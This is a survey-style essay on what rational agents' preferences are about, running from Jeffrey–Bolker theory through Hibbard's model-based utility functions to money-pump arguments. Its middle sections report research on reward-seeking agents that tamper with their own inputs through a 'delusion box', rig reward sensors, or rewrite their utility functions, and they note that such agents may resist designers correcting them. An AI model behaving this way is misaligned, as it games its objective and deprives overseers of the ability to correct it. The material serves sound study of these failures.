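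In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) splits decision-making into two stages. The agent first settles on a small world, then reasons about it with probabilities and utilities. Greco uses a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show why the first stage is difficult. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that the walls will stay the same colour and started working out how often the wagon's wheels will turn. A third robot's bomb goes off while the robot is still listing the implications it should ignore.

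None of the robots uses probabilities. Greco concludes that every reasoner faces the problem of what to leave out, so the problem is not a special objection to expected utility. If something in the agent can pick out a manageable set of questions, those questions could be about expected utilities as easily as yes-or-no facts.

An agent that uses a small world gives no probability to some things that could happen. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and ignores the possibility that an opponent holds "an earl of quills". The player could add an extra state for "anything else", but would have no idea what calling a bet is worth in that state. Greco thinks it better to stay ready to replace the whole small world when something unexpected turns up. He admits that how people build one in the first place is not yet "remotely well understood", so the well-understood part begins only after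 most of the hard choices about the objects of preference have been made.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that a swimmer might get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp and drowning are. This regress from one uncertain outcome to the next would end if consequences were complete worlds, but Jeffrey and Bolker allow it to continue. In their theory, an agent assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim", and there is no separate class of final outcomes.

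If A and B are propositions that cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the keeper has left a message for the vet. It gives a probability of 0.2 to a first visit tonight, which it values at 10, and a probability of 0.6 to a first visit tomorrow, which it values at 2. The value of "the vet comes tonight or tomorrow" is

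(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 3.2 / 0.8 = 4.

These utilities measure how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose the remaining possibility, that the vet does not come by the end of tomorrow, has probability 0.2 and value −6. Before any news arrives, the keeper's situation is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2. Learning that the vet will come no later than tomorrow would be good news, because its value of 4 is more than 2. Learning that the visit will be tomorrow would be neither good nor bad, because its value is also 2.

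The value of a partial state therefore depends on beliefs as well as desires. If the keeper thought a visit tonight had probability 0.6 and a visit tomorrow 0.2, "the vet comes tonight or tomorrow" would be worth 8 instead of 4, even though the keeper's desires were the same. Jones's mistake was to break the averaging rule. Jones valued the convertible at 8, but if it is worth 10 with a holiday and 5 without, and the chance of a holiday is 30 per cent, it must be worth 6.5. A finer description cannot reverse the choice of an agent that obeys the rule, but the rule does not help Jones think of the holiday.

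The rule relates each proposition to the more specific ones that make it up, and it works the same way at every level of detail, so the theory doesn't need complete worlds. A world would be a proposition specific enough to settle every question. The agent would have to assign utilities to worlds first only if it calculated all its other utilities from them. The keeper can instead value "the vet comes by tomorrow" directly, and check that utility against those of "tonight" and "tomorrow" when it thinks of them. Bolker's axioms even exclude maximally specific propositions, because they require the set of propositions to be "atomless", meaning that any proposition in it can be divided further, as the swim divides into swims with and without cramp.

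But an atomless set is infinite, so no bounded agent can have an opinion on everything in it. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't require an agent to describe a complete world, but it does require the agent to rank infinitely many partial descriptions. The keeper's actual preferences could be at most a finite part of such a ranking.

Bolker proved that preferences fit the theory if they satisfy four conditions on a suitable set of propositions:

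- The agent's ranking is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous, in a technical sense.
- "A or B" always ranks between A and B when they are incompatible, and level with them if they rank equally. This is the averaging axiom.
- A certain test for equal probability always gives the same answer. This is the impartiality axiom.

The test starts with two incompatible propositions, A and B, that are equally welcome, and joins each to a third, C, that is incompatible with both and less welcome. Suppose A and B are worth 10 and C is worth 0, and A has probability 0.2 and C has probability 0.4. Then "A or C" is worth 2/0.6, or about 3.3. If B also has probability 0.2, "B or C" is worth the same, but if B has probability 0.4, "B or C" is worth 4/0.8 = 5. The agent is indifferent between the two combinations only if A and B are equally probable, and the impartiality axiom requires the same verdict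 whichever third proposition one uses. Broome objects that this axiom makes sense only to someone who already accepts expected utility, but adds that one of Savage's postulates has the same fault.

Preferences over propositions reveal less about an agent than preferences over Savage's acts. Suppose the keeper thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the dogs are well, values their being well at 1 and their being unwell at −1, and gives no proposition a value outside that range. Bolker's uniqueness theorem implies that another keeper could rank every proposition in the same order while thinking there is a 75 per cent chance that the dogs are well, and valuing their being well at 2/3 and their being unwell at −2. An observer who knew the complete ranking of propositions could not tell which keeper thought the dogs more likely to be unwell and which was more afraid of the consequences if they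 were.

### Richness and austerity

Savage obtains unique probabilities because his agents also rank acts that nobody could perform. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, examine his assumption that, for every consequence, some act produces it in every state. The cook in Savage's omelet example would need an act that yields a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. In their own example, a traveller would have to consider arriving on a flight that the airline has cancelled. They list Shafer and Joyce among the critics who found this assumption hard to accept.

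Subjective naturalism, a position put forward in 2025, turns such complaints into a general argument for the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. On this view, the agent is a physical system like any other, and a theory of its preferences must meet two requirements. The theory must cover every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about the agent itself (richness), and it must never require the agent to rank anything the agent believes to be impossible (austerity).

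In Savage's theory, an agent can give a probability to rain but not to "I will fill the bowls", because acts are not part of the states. Any assignment of consequences to states also counts as an act, so the agent has to rank acts such as "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it does not". In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, "I will fill the bowls" is a proposition like any other, so the agent can give it a probability. The agent combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", using the probabilities it already gives them, so it never has to imagine rain causing a war. It does not rank propositions it considers impossible.

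Savage assumes that, for every consequence, some act has that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu show that, for acts with finitely many possible consequences, his theory needs only at least two such acts of unequal value. But the cook would still have to rank "into the bowl if the egg is good, into the bin if it is rotten", which nobody can carry out without first inspecting the egg. The cook's own acts would also still have no probabilities.

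Richness also creates a difficulty. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each choose to act nice or nasty. If both of you are nice, you each get 5, and if both are nasty, you each get 1. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You think so alike that you have, say, a 90 per cent chance of making the same choice. The proposition "I act nice" is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet you get more by being nasty whatever your twin does, and your choice has no effect on hers.

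Most people conclude that you should act nasty, so simply choosing the act with the higher utility would be a mistake. Broome answers that the theory is sound as an account of what is good news, but needs supplementing as an account of what to do. Supporters of subjective naturalism likewise separate the framework from the rule for choosing, and a causal rule can use the same propositions. But then the ranking of propositions doesn't settle the agent's choices without an account of which propositions the agent controls.

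### The never-pressed button again

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues for this theory on the grounds that an agent's beliefs and preferences concern whatever it can think about, so tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. Demski found it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions". Under this theory, an agent needs to know how to revise its expectations as it goes along, but never has to evaluate a complete world.

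The button is worth 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. No program can compute that utility from a complete history, but an agent that ranks propositions can give 10 to "I press it some day" and −10 to "I never press it". It then needs only the probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it ever will is 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

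| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Value of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each entry can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. An agent with these expectations would press the button at once, because "I press it today" is worth 10. Demski uses this example to illustrate consistent updating and does not claim that it resolves the paradox.

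The example depends on a convenient choice of probabilities, as Vanessa Kosoy showed in a review of the essay. Suppose someone writes a random computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process by picking a random program, running it, and checking whether it has halted yet. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate, but we can never tell how far it is below the true value.

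The value of the situation, 20 times that probability minus 10, is then uncomputable too. If the keeper could swap this button for something with a known value, it might be unable to work out whether it should. Ranking propositions makes an uncomputable utility function harmless only when the relevant averages are computable, and Kosoy asked how often that would be.

Demski's preferred version uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and does not require exact averages. Each probability can be thought of as the price of a bet on the claim. The prices may be wrong, and the agent may revise them in any way, as long as no feasible betting strategy can keep making money from them at limited risk. Demski proposes treating utility the same way, as an uncertain quantity that the agent estimates, with no underlying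 utility function.

This would let the keeper assign a value to Kosoy's button, but would not guarantee that the value is right. Demski concedes that logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions such as whether a program halts. An agent that gains something from each delay could put off pressing its own button for ever while still believing that it will press it one day. That belief would be coherent, but Demski thinks people might still object strongly to a system that worked like this.

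Kosoy's other complaint is about what the propositions are. She agrees that it is natural to define preferences on things like human welfare rather than on quantum fields. But she thinks a complete theory would have to state the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the propositions' values, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski's essay does none of this. Kosoy also denies that the change is necessary, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function.

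*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) offers one way to meet the demand for a language. It also starts from the observation that real problems do not come with a list of states and outcomes. The agents in its theory choose between programs written in a formal syntax, such as "if the dog is limping, call the vet, otherwise wait". The keeper therefore ranks programs, though this does not answer Kosoy's question about uncomputable averages.

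In a later comment, Demski accepted that the essay had conflated separate points. One can attach both beliefs and utilities to propositions without assuming worlds, whatever one thinks about computability. Kosoy's button example counts against the hope that propositions make uncomputable preferences easy to handle, but it is not an objection to a keeper ranking "the dogs are fed" above its denial.

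### Other things being equal

Although Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions can be incomplete descriptions, the agent's ranking of them has to be complete. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle described a weaker kind of preference that doesn't require a complete ranking. They interpreted a goal as a partial state that the agent prefers to its absence, other things being equal. An agent with the goal "the dogs are fed" prefers any situation in which they are fed to one that differs only in that they are not.

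A preference with other things held equal involves no probabilities, so it differs from the value of news. Learning that the dogs have been fed might be bad news for the keeper if it meant a burglar had brought the meat. The keeper could still have the goal of feeding them, because the burglar's presence is one of the things held equal.

Goals of this kind are easy to store and combine, but they leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose the keeper wants the dogs fed and the kennel quiet. Fed and quiet is best, and hungry and noisy is worst, but the two goals do not determine whether "fed and noisy" is better than "hungry and quiet". Ten such goals give 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs of combinations. The goals determine which member of a pair is better only if one achieves everything the other does and more, which is true of 58,025 pairs, or about 11 per cent.

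The completeness axiom therefore fails, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not supply a utility function. Any function that gives each goal some positive weight fits all the keeper's preferences, whether feeding counts a hundred times as much as quiet or a hundredth as much. To choose between "fed and noisy" and "hungry and quiet", the keeper needs a preference that its goals do not contain.

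What "other things being equal" means also depends on which other things the agent's description lists. If it lists the amount of food left in the store, the keeper compares fed dogs with hungry dogs when the store is equally full in both cases. If it instead lists the amount of food bought, the keeper compares fed dogs and an emptier store with hungry dogs and a fuller one. A keeper could easily prefer fed dogs in the first comparison but not in the second, although both preferences count as preferring that the dogs be fed, other things being equal.

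## The view that preferences attach to the agent's internal model

Suppose an agent that keeps a kennel prefers that the dogs be fed, "other things being equal". The other things are those listed in the agent's internal model, which is its own description of the kennel. On the internal-model view, the agent's preferences are also about things in that model, such as the value of a variable for the brown dog's health.

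In the simplest theory of this kind, there are no hidden variables and the agent ranks its inputs. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. The input includes a number called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. This suits a bounded agent because inputs are small and always available, but the theory fails when the agent can change its own inputs.

### The delusion box

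Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that can alter an agent's inputs from the world before they reach it. The photograph in front of the keeper's camera is a crude example. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on the inputs that come back. At first the box passes all inputs through unchanged.

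Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the world contains a box, and let m be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it can deliver a reward of 1 at every step, so using it is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·m + (1 − P), because the agent averages m in a world with a box and cannot get more than 1 in a world without one. The agent will therefore use the box once

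P > P·m + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − m).

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 by honest work will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Both figures are upper limits because they assume perfect rewards in a world without a box, which an agent can rarely count on. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

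A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its inputs show success, halved for each step of delay. If a box lets the agent fake its inputs, and three faked inputs would look like success, using the box is worth at least P·2⁻³, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box working. If the real job takes ten steps, doing it is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly will also use the box, because it can feed itself inputs that are easy to predict.

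A knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. It wants a history that its starting beliefs made improbable, because such a history rules out many of the worlds it considered possible. Inputs the agent writes for itself rule out very few. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal knowledge-seeker, which plans with full knowledge of its environment, will not consistently use the box, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems.

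### Inputs alone, or inputs and actions

The utility functions of the goal-seeking and reward-seeking agents depend only on inputs. An interaction history also contains the agent's actions, so a utility function over whole histories can penalise it for covering its lens.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that is meant to gather diamonds on a grid. By visiting a certain square, the agent can make fake diamonds appear in its view. A reward function that rewards only the history "one step up, one step right, then stop" would make faking worthless, but anyone who could write that function could have programmed those moves directly. A useful function would recognise a finished job however the agent did it, which requires interpreting the history.

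A model provides an interpretation of the agent's interaction history but adds no information to it. The agent's beliefs about the diamonds summarise that history, so any preference about those beliefs is also a preference about interaction histories. The agent therefore has the same evidence under the internal-model view as under the input view, but uses it differently.

### Hibbard's two steps

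The AI researcher Bill Hibbard wanted a solution to the delusion box that would work for many different goals, and he did not think knowledge-seeking was one. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2014), he objects that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised goals and may avoid the box only if it cannot produce random noise.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) uses his concern for his own dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were in the kitchen and, since he could hear nothing, that they were resting. He cared about their happiness, and he judged it from his mental model instead of from what he could see or hear at that moment. If he watched a film that evening, he would see and hear things that weren't happening, but he would use them to update only his model of make-believe worlds.

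His utility function for an artificial agent has two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment. Each candidate model is a program q, and the agent picks the one that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q),

where h is the interaction history so far and the length is in bits. Suppose the inputs so far are 1, 0, 1. In one of Hibbard's illustrations, a program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the first program is even one bit longer, the coin wins, because an extra bit halves a program's score. After a longer run in which four-fifths of the inputs are 1s, the first program would win.

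In the second step, the agent calculates utility from the model's hidden variables. It usually can't tell what values they have taken, so it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q)·u_q(h, z),

where z is one possible history of the hidden variables. Suppose the keeper's utility is 1 if the dogs are well and 0 if they are not. If its model gives a probability of 0.9 that they are well, its utility is 0.9.

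The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so the designer can't know what variables the model will contain. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", perhaps with photographs and a physical description. The agent spends a training period learning about its environment. A matching procedure then looks for the part of the learned model that fits the specification, and the agent switches to its permanent utility function. Hibbard assumes that recognition software can do the matching.

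Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the difference to two formulas. For an action a that could lead to states s and rewards r, a reward-seeking agent maximises

Σ P(s | a)·P(r | s)·r,

and a utility-maximising agent maximises

Σ P(s | a)·u(s).

Tampering with the reward sensor can raise the first sum but not the second, which doesn't contain r. Everitt and Hutter compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its users the most pleasant delusions and makes them useless to the real world. The reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, unlike the utility-maximising agent.

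### A world with three hidden variables

In Hibbard's main example, the environment consists of three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

- The new s is 1 if exactly one of the old r and the old v was 1, and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.01, it comes out the wrong way round.
- The new r is the old s.
- The new v is the old r.

Unless s comes out wrong, the variables either stay at 0 or go through a cycle of seven steps:

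| Step | s (visible) | r (never visible) | v (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's inputs show s and v. The agent can also override both inputs with any values it chooses, so the override acts as a delusion box. At each step the agent guesses 0 or 1. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals the environment variable that its inputs don't show, and 0 otherwise.

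The agent has to infer that an unobserved variable exists. It sees s = 1 and v = 0 at both step 1 and step 4, but different inputs follow, so the position in the cycle must depend on something other than the two visible values. If the agent switches the override on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been without the override, so the position must be stored outside the agent's inputs. Hibbard wrote a short program to try all 1,458 candidates for the simplest kind of explanation, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. An unlucky run of random errors could still mislead the agent, so he claims only that it is very likely to learn the right model. In that model, the specification "the variable that is not observed" matches r.

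A short proof shows that the agent leaves its inputs alone. The expected utility of guessing 1 is the probability that r is 1, and the expected utility of guessing 0 is the probability that r is 0. The agent therefore does best when one of those probabilities is as high as possible. With the override on, it can't see s and v, so its estimates of r get worse. Since the utility function doesn't depend on what the inputs show, the override has no offsetting benefit, and the agent keeps it off.

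In the later book, Hibbard puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 when it watches and 0.5 when it leaves the override on. But his equations imply that a watching agent always guesses correctly, because the current r is a copy of the previous s, which the agent has just seen. The random errors matter only once it stops watching. After one unseen step it guesses correctly 99 per cent of the time, after 7 about 96 per cent, after 70 about 72 per cent and after 350 about 51 per cent.

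Hibbard's second example uses a variable that the agent can see but has to predict one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. With the override on, it averages 0.5.

A small change to this example shows how much the object of preference matters. If the guess had to match the agent's input instead of the variable, the agent could use the override to display its own guess and be right every time.

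| What the guess must match | Override off | Override on |
|---|---|---|
| The variable in the environment | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The input that displays it | 0.875 | 1 |

While the override is off, both agents make the same guesses and get the same scores.

### How far the examples generalise

Hibbard acknowledges that he has given two examples and has not proved that any broad class of agents avoids delusion. He argues more generally that an agent with a model-based utility function has to make its estimates of hidden variables more accurate to maximise its utility, and so has to keep observing. This is true in his examples because the agent earns utility by guessing correctly.

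The keeper wants its dogs to be well, which is different from wanting to know whether they are. If it is 90 per cent sure that they are well, it would find them well nine times out of ten if it looked, so the average chance that they are well is 0.9 whether it looks or not. Looking helps only if the keeper can act on what it sees. If a vet could cure half of the illnesses it discovered, looking would raise the chance of healthy dogs to 0.95. A keeper with a model-based utility function therefore gains nothing by covering its lens, but it has a reason to keep the lens clear only when it could use the information.

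Hibbard also points out that if a world has no randomness, an agent that has learned its rules can predict everything without looking. If the error rate in the first example were zero, the agent could leave the override on forever and still guess r correctly. Hibbard's answer to this problem is that the real universe is random, so agents in it will always need fresh observations.

His method also depends on the specification, which may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. The agent then either fails or keeps searching. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a specification. Everitt and Hutter add that the agent's representation of the world may be opaque to its designers, as in a neural network, which makes it very hard to define a good utility function on it. The model may also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*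 (Hibbard 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Would the agent rewrite its own goals?

Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that refuses to deceive its camera will also not change its utility function to one that is easier to satisfy. The agent judges each possible change by its present utility function, and its present policy already chooses the best available actions by that standard, so no other policy can score strictly higher. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment can neither read nor alter its program. The result holds for any utility function, model-based or not.

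Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much depends on using the present utility function. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a command that would change its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Over an unlimited future these weights add up to 10, so carrying on unchanged would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

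A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. The change would be worth 1 × 10 = 10, so it makes the change. A "realistic" agent judges by its present function and foresees that its later self, satisfied with any move, would play badly. If bad play earned 0.1 per step, the change would be worth 1, so the agent declines. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function but does not foresee that the change would affect its play. It values both options at 6, so it might make the change by accident.

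Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, at least in the situations the agent reaches. Hibbard proves only that some optimal policy makes no changes, which is also true of ignorant agents. The drawback of the stronger result is that a realistic agent will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. Hibbard sees the same conflict in his own proposal, where the agent's model and utility function are approximations that should improve as it learns, but an agent that maximises its current approximation may have a reason to block the improvements.

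### Wentworth's latent variables

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values are functions of the latent variables in their models, and that the true values of those variables matter, rather than people's estimates of them. If Hibbard's formula produces an estimate of a 0.9 chance that the dogs are well, then on this view the agent cares about whether the dogs actually are well.

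The essay describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a place that the news rarely covers. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world equal to a similar one without the genocide, even though they prefer the second. An AI that learned from such rankings might conclude that people only want mass killings kept out of the news.

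People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so those values can't take complete physical descriptions as their input. This seems to conflict with another intuition, that people want others to actually be happy, not just look happy. On Wentworth's account, the model supplies the terms of the preference ("this person is happy") and the world determines whether it is satisfied. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility under its current model, but utility is a function of the variables themselves, not of the agent's estimates of them. For example, you might hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and that preference could be satisfied even if you never find out.

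On the internal-model view, whether the keeper's hidden kidney illness is bad depends on what the keeper ranks. If it ranks the health scores in its model, an illness that never affects those scores is not bad. If it ranks the health that the scores estimate, the illness is bad even though the keeper will never know about it. In that second case, the result is the same as on the views that rank world-states or partial states, as long as the model's health variable corresponds to something real.

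Wentworth uses lazy evaluation, as with the million dogs, to explain how a bounded agent could have preferences about people it will never meet. Some of these preferences may never affect its choices. If nothing you do could change a stranger's happiness, your behaviour gives no evidence of how much you value it. Someone who thinks preferences are just patterns of choice would deny that you have such a preference. Wentworth answers from introspection: "And yet, I do value it."

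*The Pointers Problem Distilled* also mentions an ambiguity about whether latent variables are practical tools or commitments about what exists. The keeper's health variable might stand for a real condition of the dog, or it might just be a number that helps predict the next image. The variable has a true value for the keeper to care about only if it stands for something, and it may be hard to say what that is from within a different model.

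### Reward as evidence

If preferences are about latent variables, inputs still matter as evidence about those variables. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* extends this to reward, treating it as evidence from which people learn what they value. In a 2026 presentation, de Font Reaulx similarly proposed that biological reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to increase. Standard reinforcement learning uses reward as both the signal and the target, but de Font Reaulx argues that natural agents keep the two separate.

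Treating reward as evidence doesn't prevent self-deception if the agent can choose its evidence. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that doesn't know its true utility function and learns about it from rewards. In the simplest version, the agent takes a reward of 1 as proof that the current state is worth 1. When it considers rigging its sensor to report 1, it predicts that it would then learn that the rigged state is worth 1. Its calculation therefore reduces to maximizing expected reward, so it rigs the sensor.

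Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to have the agent compare two predictions before each action. It predicts what the sensor will report and how much the resulting state is worth, according to its current beliefs about its utility function. Suppose the agent thinks a state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 but is certain that the rigged sensor would report 1. The predictions disagree, so the agent is not allowed to take the action. They compare this to checking the fridge for milk. Deciding to look gives you no evidence about whether there is milk, but what you see does. If you hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door, you know in advance what you will see, so seeing it is no evidence that there is milk.

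### Three rules for the keeper

People often run together three rules that an agent could follow. Suppose the keeper can either feed the dogs tonight or fake the feed by playing old footage in front of its camera. Its present model predicts these probabilities:

| What the keeper tries to make likely | Feed the dogs | Fake the feed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good camera footage | 0.9 | 1 | Fake |
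| The dogs are well | 0.9 | 0.5 | Feed |
| The keeper later believes they are well | 0.9 | 1 | Fake |

The keeper makes all three calculations inside its own computer with the same model, but each scores a different part of the prediction, as in de Blanc's argument about imagined futures. The footage rule scores the images that will arrive, the dogs rule scores the dogs, and the belief rule scores the keeper's later opinion of the dogs.

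The keeper can reach the belief of 1 in the bottom row only by tampering with itself, for example by deleting its record of the fake or altering the model that will interpret the footage. If it remembered the fake, it would learn nothing from good footage and would still think that the dogs had a 0.5 chance of being well. An agent that expects to remember everything and reason correctly cannot expect any plan to make it more confident than it is entitled to be now, because if it knew that it would later be certain with good reason, it could already be certain. An agent that cannot tamper with itself in this way will make the same choice under the belief rule as under the dogs rule.

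Hibbard's utility function scores a future history by the probability that the hidden variable has the right value. This resembles the belief rule, but the function agrees with the dogs rule because the history includes the agent's actions. A history that includes the fake scores 0.5, however good the footage is. Hibbard warns that a utility function that ignored actions could not account for the agent having blocked its own view. In the 2014 book, he also keeps the history that the agent uses to infer its model separate from the future histories it evaluates with that model. Otherwise, an agent could plan to give itself inputs that would later lead it to infer a more favorable model.

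The hedonistic chess player makes the mistake of relying on the standards of a later self that it can alter, much as a keeper following the belief rule relies on the opinion of a later self that it can deceive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the remedy, which is to evaluate future situations with the agent's current reward function and predictive model.

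"Preferences over experience" can refer to any of the three rules. It can mean that an agent wants certain sensations (the footage rule) or that it wants to be convinced that things are going well (the belief rule). An operation on a sick dog would satisfy the belief rule but not the footage rule, because the footage would look dreadful but the keeper would end up confident that the dog was well. The phrase can also mean only that an agent has to use its own model to evaluate anything, which is equally true of a keeper that follows the dogs rule and feeds the dogs.

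## The view that coherence leaves the objects of preference open

The keeper can follow the footage rule, the dogs rule or the belief rule without breaking any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as long as it always follows the same one. According to the fourth position, an agent's preferences can fit together in this way whatever they are about. People who hope that coherence restricts what preferences can be about usually start by pointing out that incoherent agents lose things for nothing.

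### How a money pump works

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines that a dean in 1955 has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. But you would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, and a full professor than an associate, because each of these posts is more prestigious and pays only a little less. The dean charges $20 for each change to the contract. After three changes, you have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer you the same changes again.

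You can escape this version by looking ahead. If you know the dean will make exactly these three offers, you can see that the third would take you back to the start, so you stop after the first and remain an assistant professor.

Gustafsson therefore describes a money pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean again makes up to three offers, but stops as soon as you accept one. The first is to keep your full professorship for $20, the second is to become an associate professor, and the third is to become an assistant professor. If you refuse all three, you remain a full professor for free. But you know that you would accept the third offer, because you prefer being an assistant professor to being a full professor. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant professor, and you would choose associate. So the first offer is a choice between being a full professor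 with $20 less and being an associate professor, and you pay the $20.

### Yudkowsky's prediction

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based a prediction about machines on examples like the following, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades the apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and an orange, which is 3 apples fewer than she started with, so she is worse off however much she values oranges. Her strategy is "dominated", meaning that another available strategy would have left her better off in one respect and worse off in none.

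The same essay describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, he behaves as if a life had a single price. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life, rejects every option above $600,000, and never sees one in between. His behaviour fits a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well, and he may never have thought of a number. Yudkowsky says the argument doesn't settle which things to value, since it starts with an administrator who already wants to save lives.

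Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that we should expect an agent to look coherent to us after enough pressure to eliminate waste. For example, an agent that will pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco spends $150 on taxis and ends up where it began. The agent may notice the waste and change itself, its programmers may fix the problem, or a training process that rewards success may remove it.

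The forecast partly allows for bounded agents. An agent might think a mathematical claim unlikely, then think of a lemma that would help prove it, and give the claim and the lemma together a higher probability than it first gave the claim alone. Perfect coherence would rule this out, but it requires too much computation. Arbital therefore makes a weaker prediction, that people won't be able to foresee any large incoherence, because the agent could have found and removed anything so easy to spot. One exception is an incoherence that never makes the agent lose anything, which would not be worth even a little computing time to fix.

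These arguments all work only if the agent ends up with less of something. Alice's story assumes that she cares about fruit and not about trading, and the taxi story assumes that the passenger doesn't enjoy the ride.

### Shah's construction

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history it produces and 0 to every other history. The same construction makes the taxi passenger's $150 circular trip optimal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an everyday example in which someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They wanted a few days in Paris, so the airline has not used them as a money pump, even though they paid to end up where they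 started.

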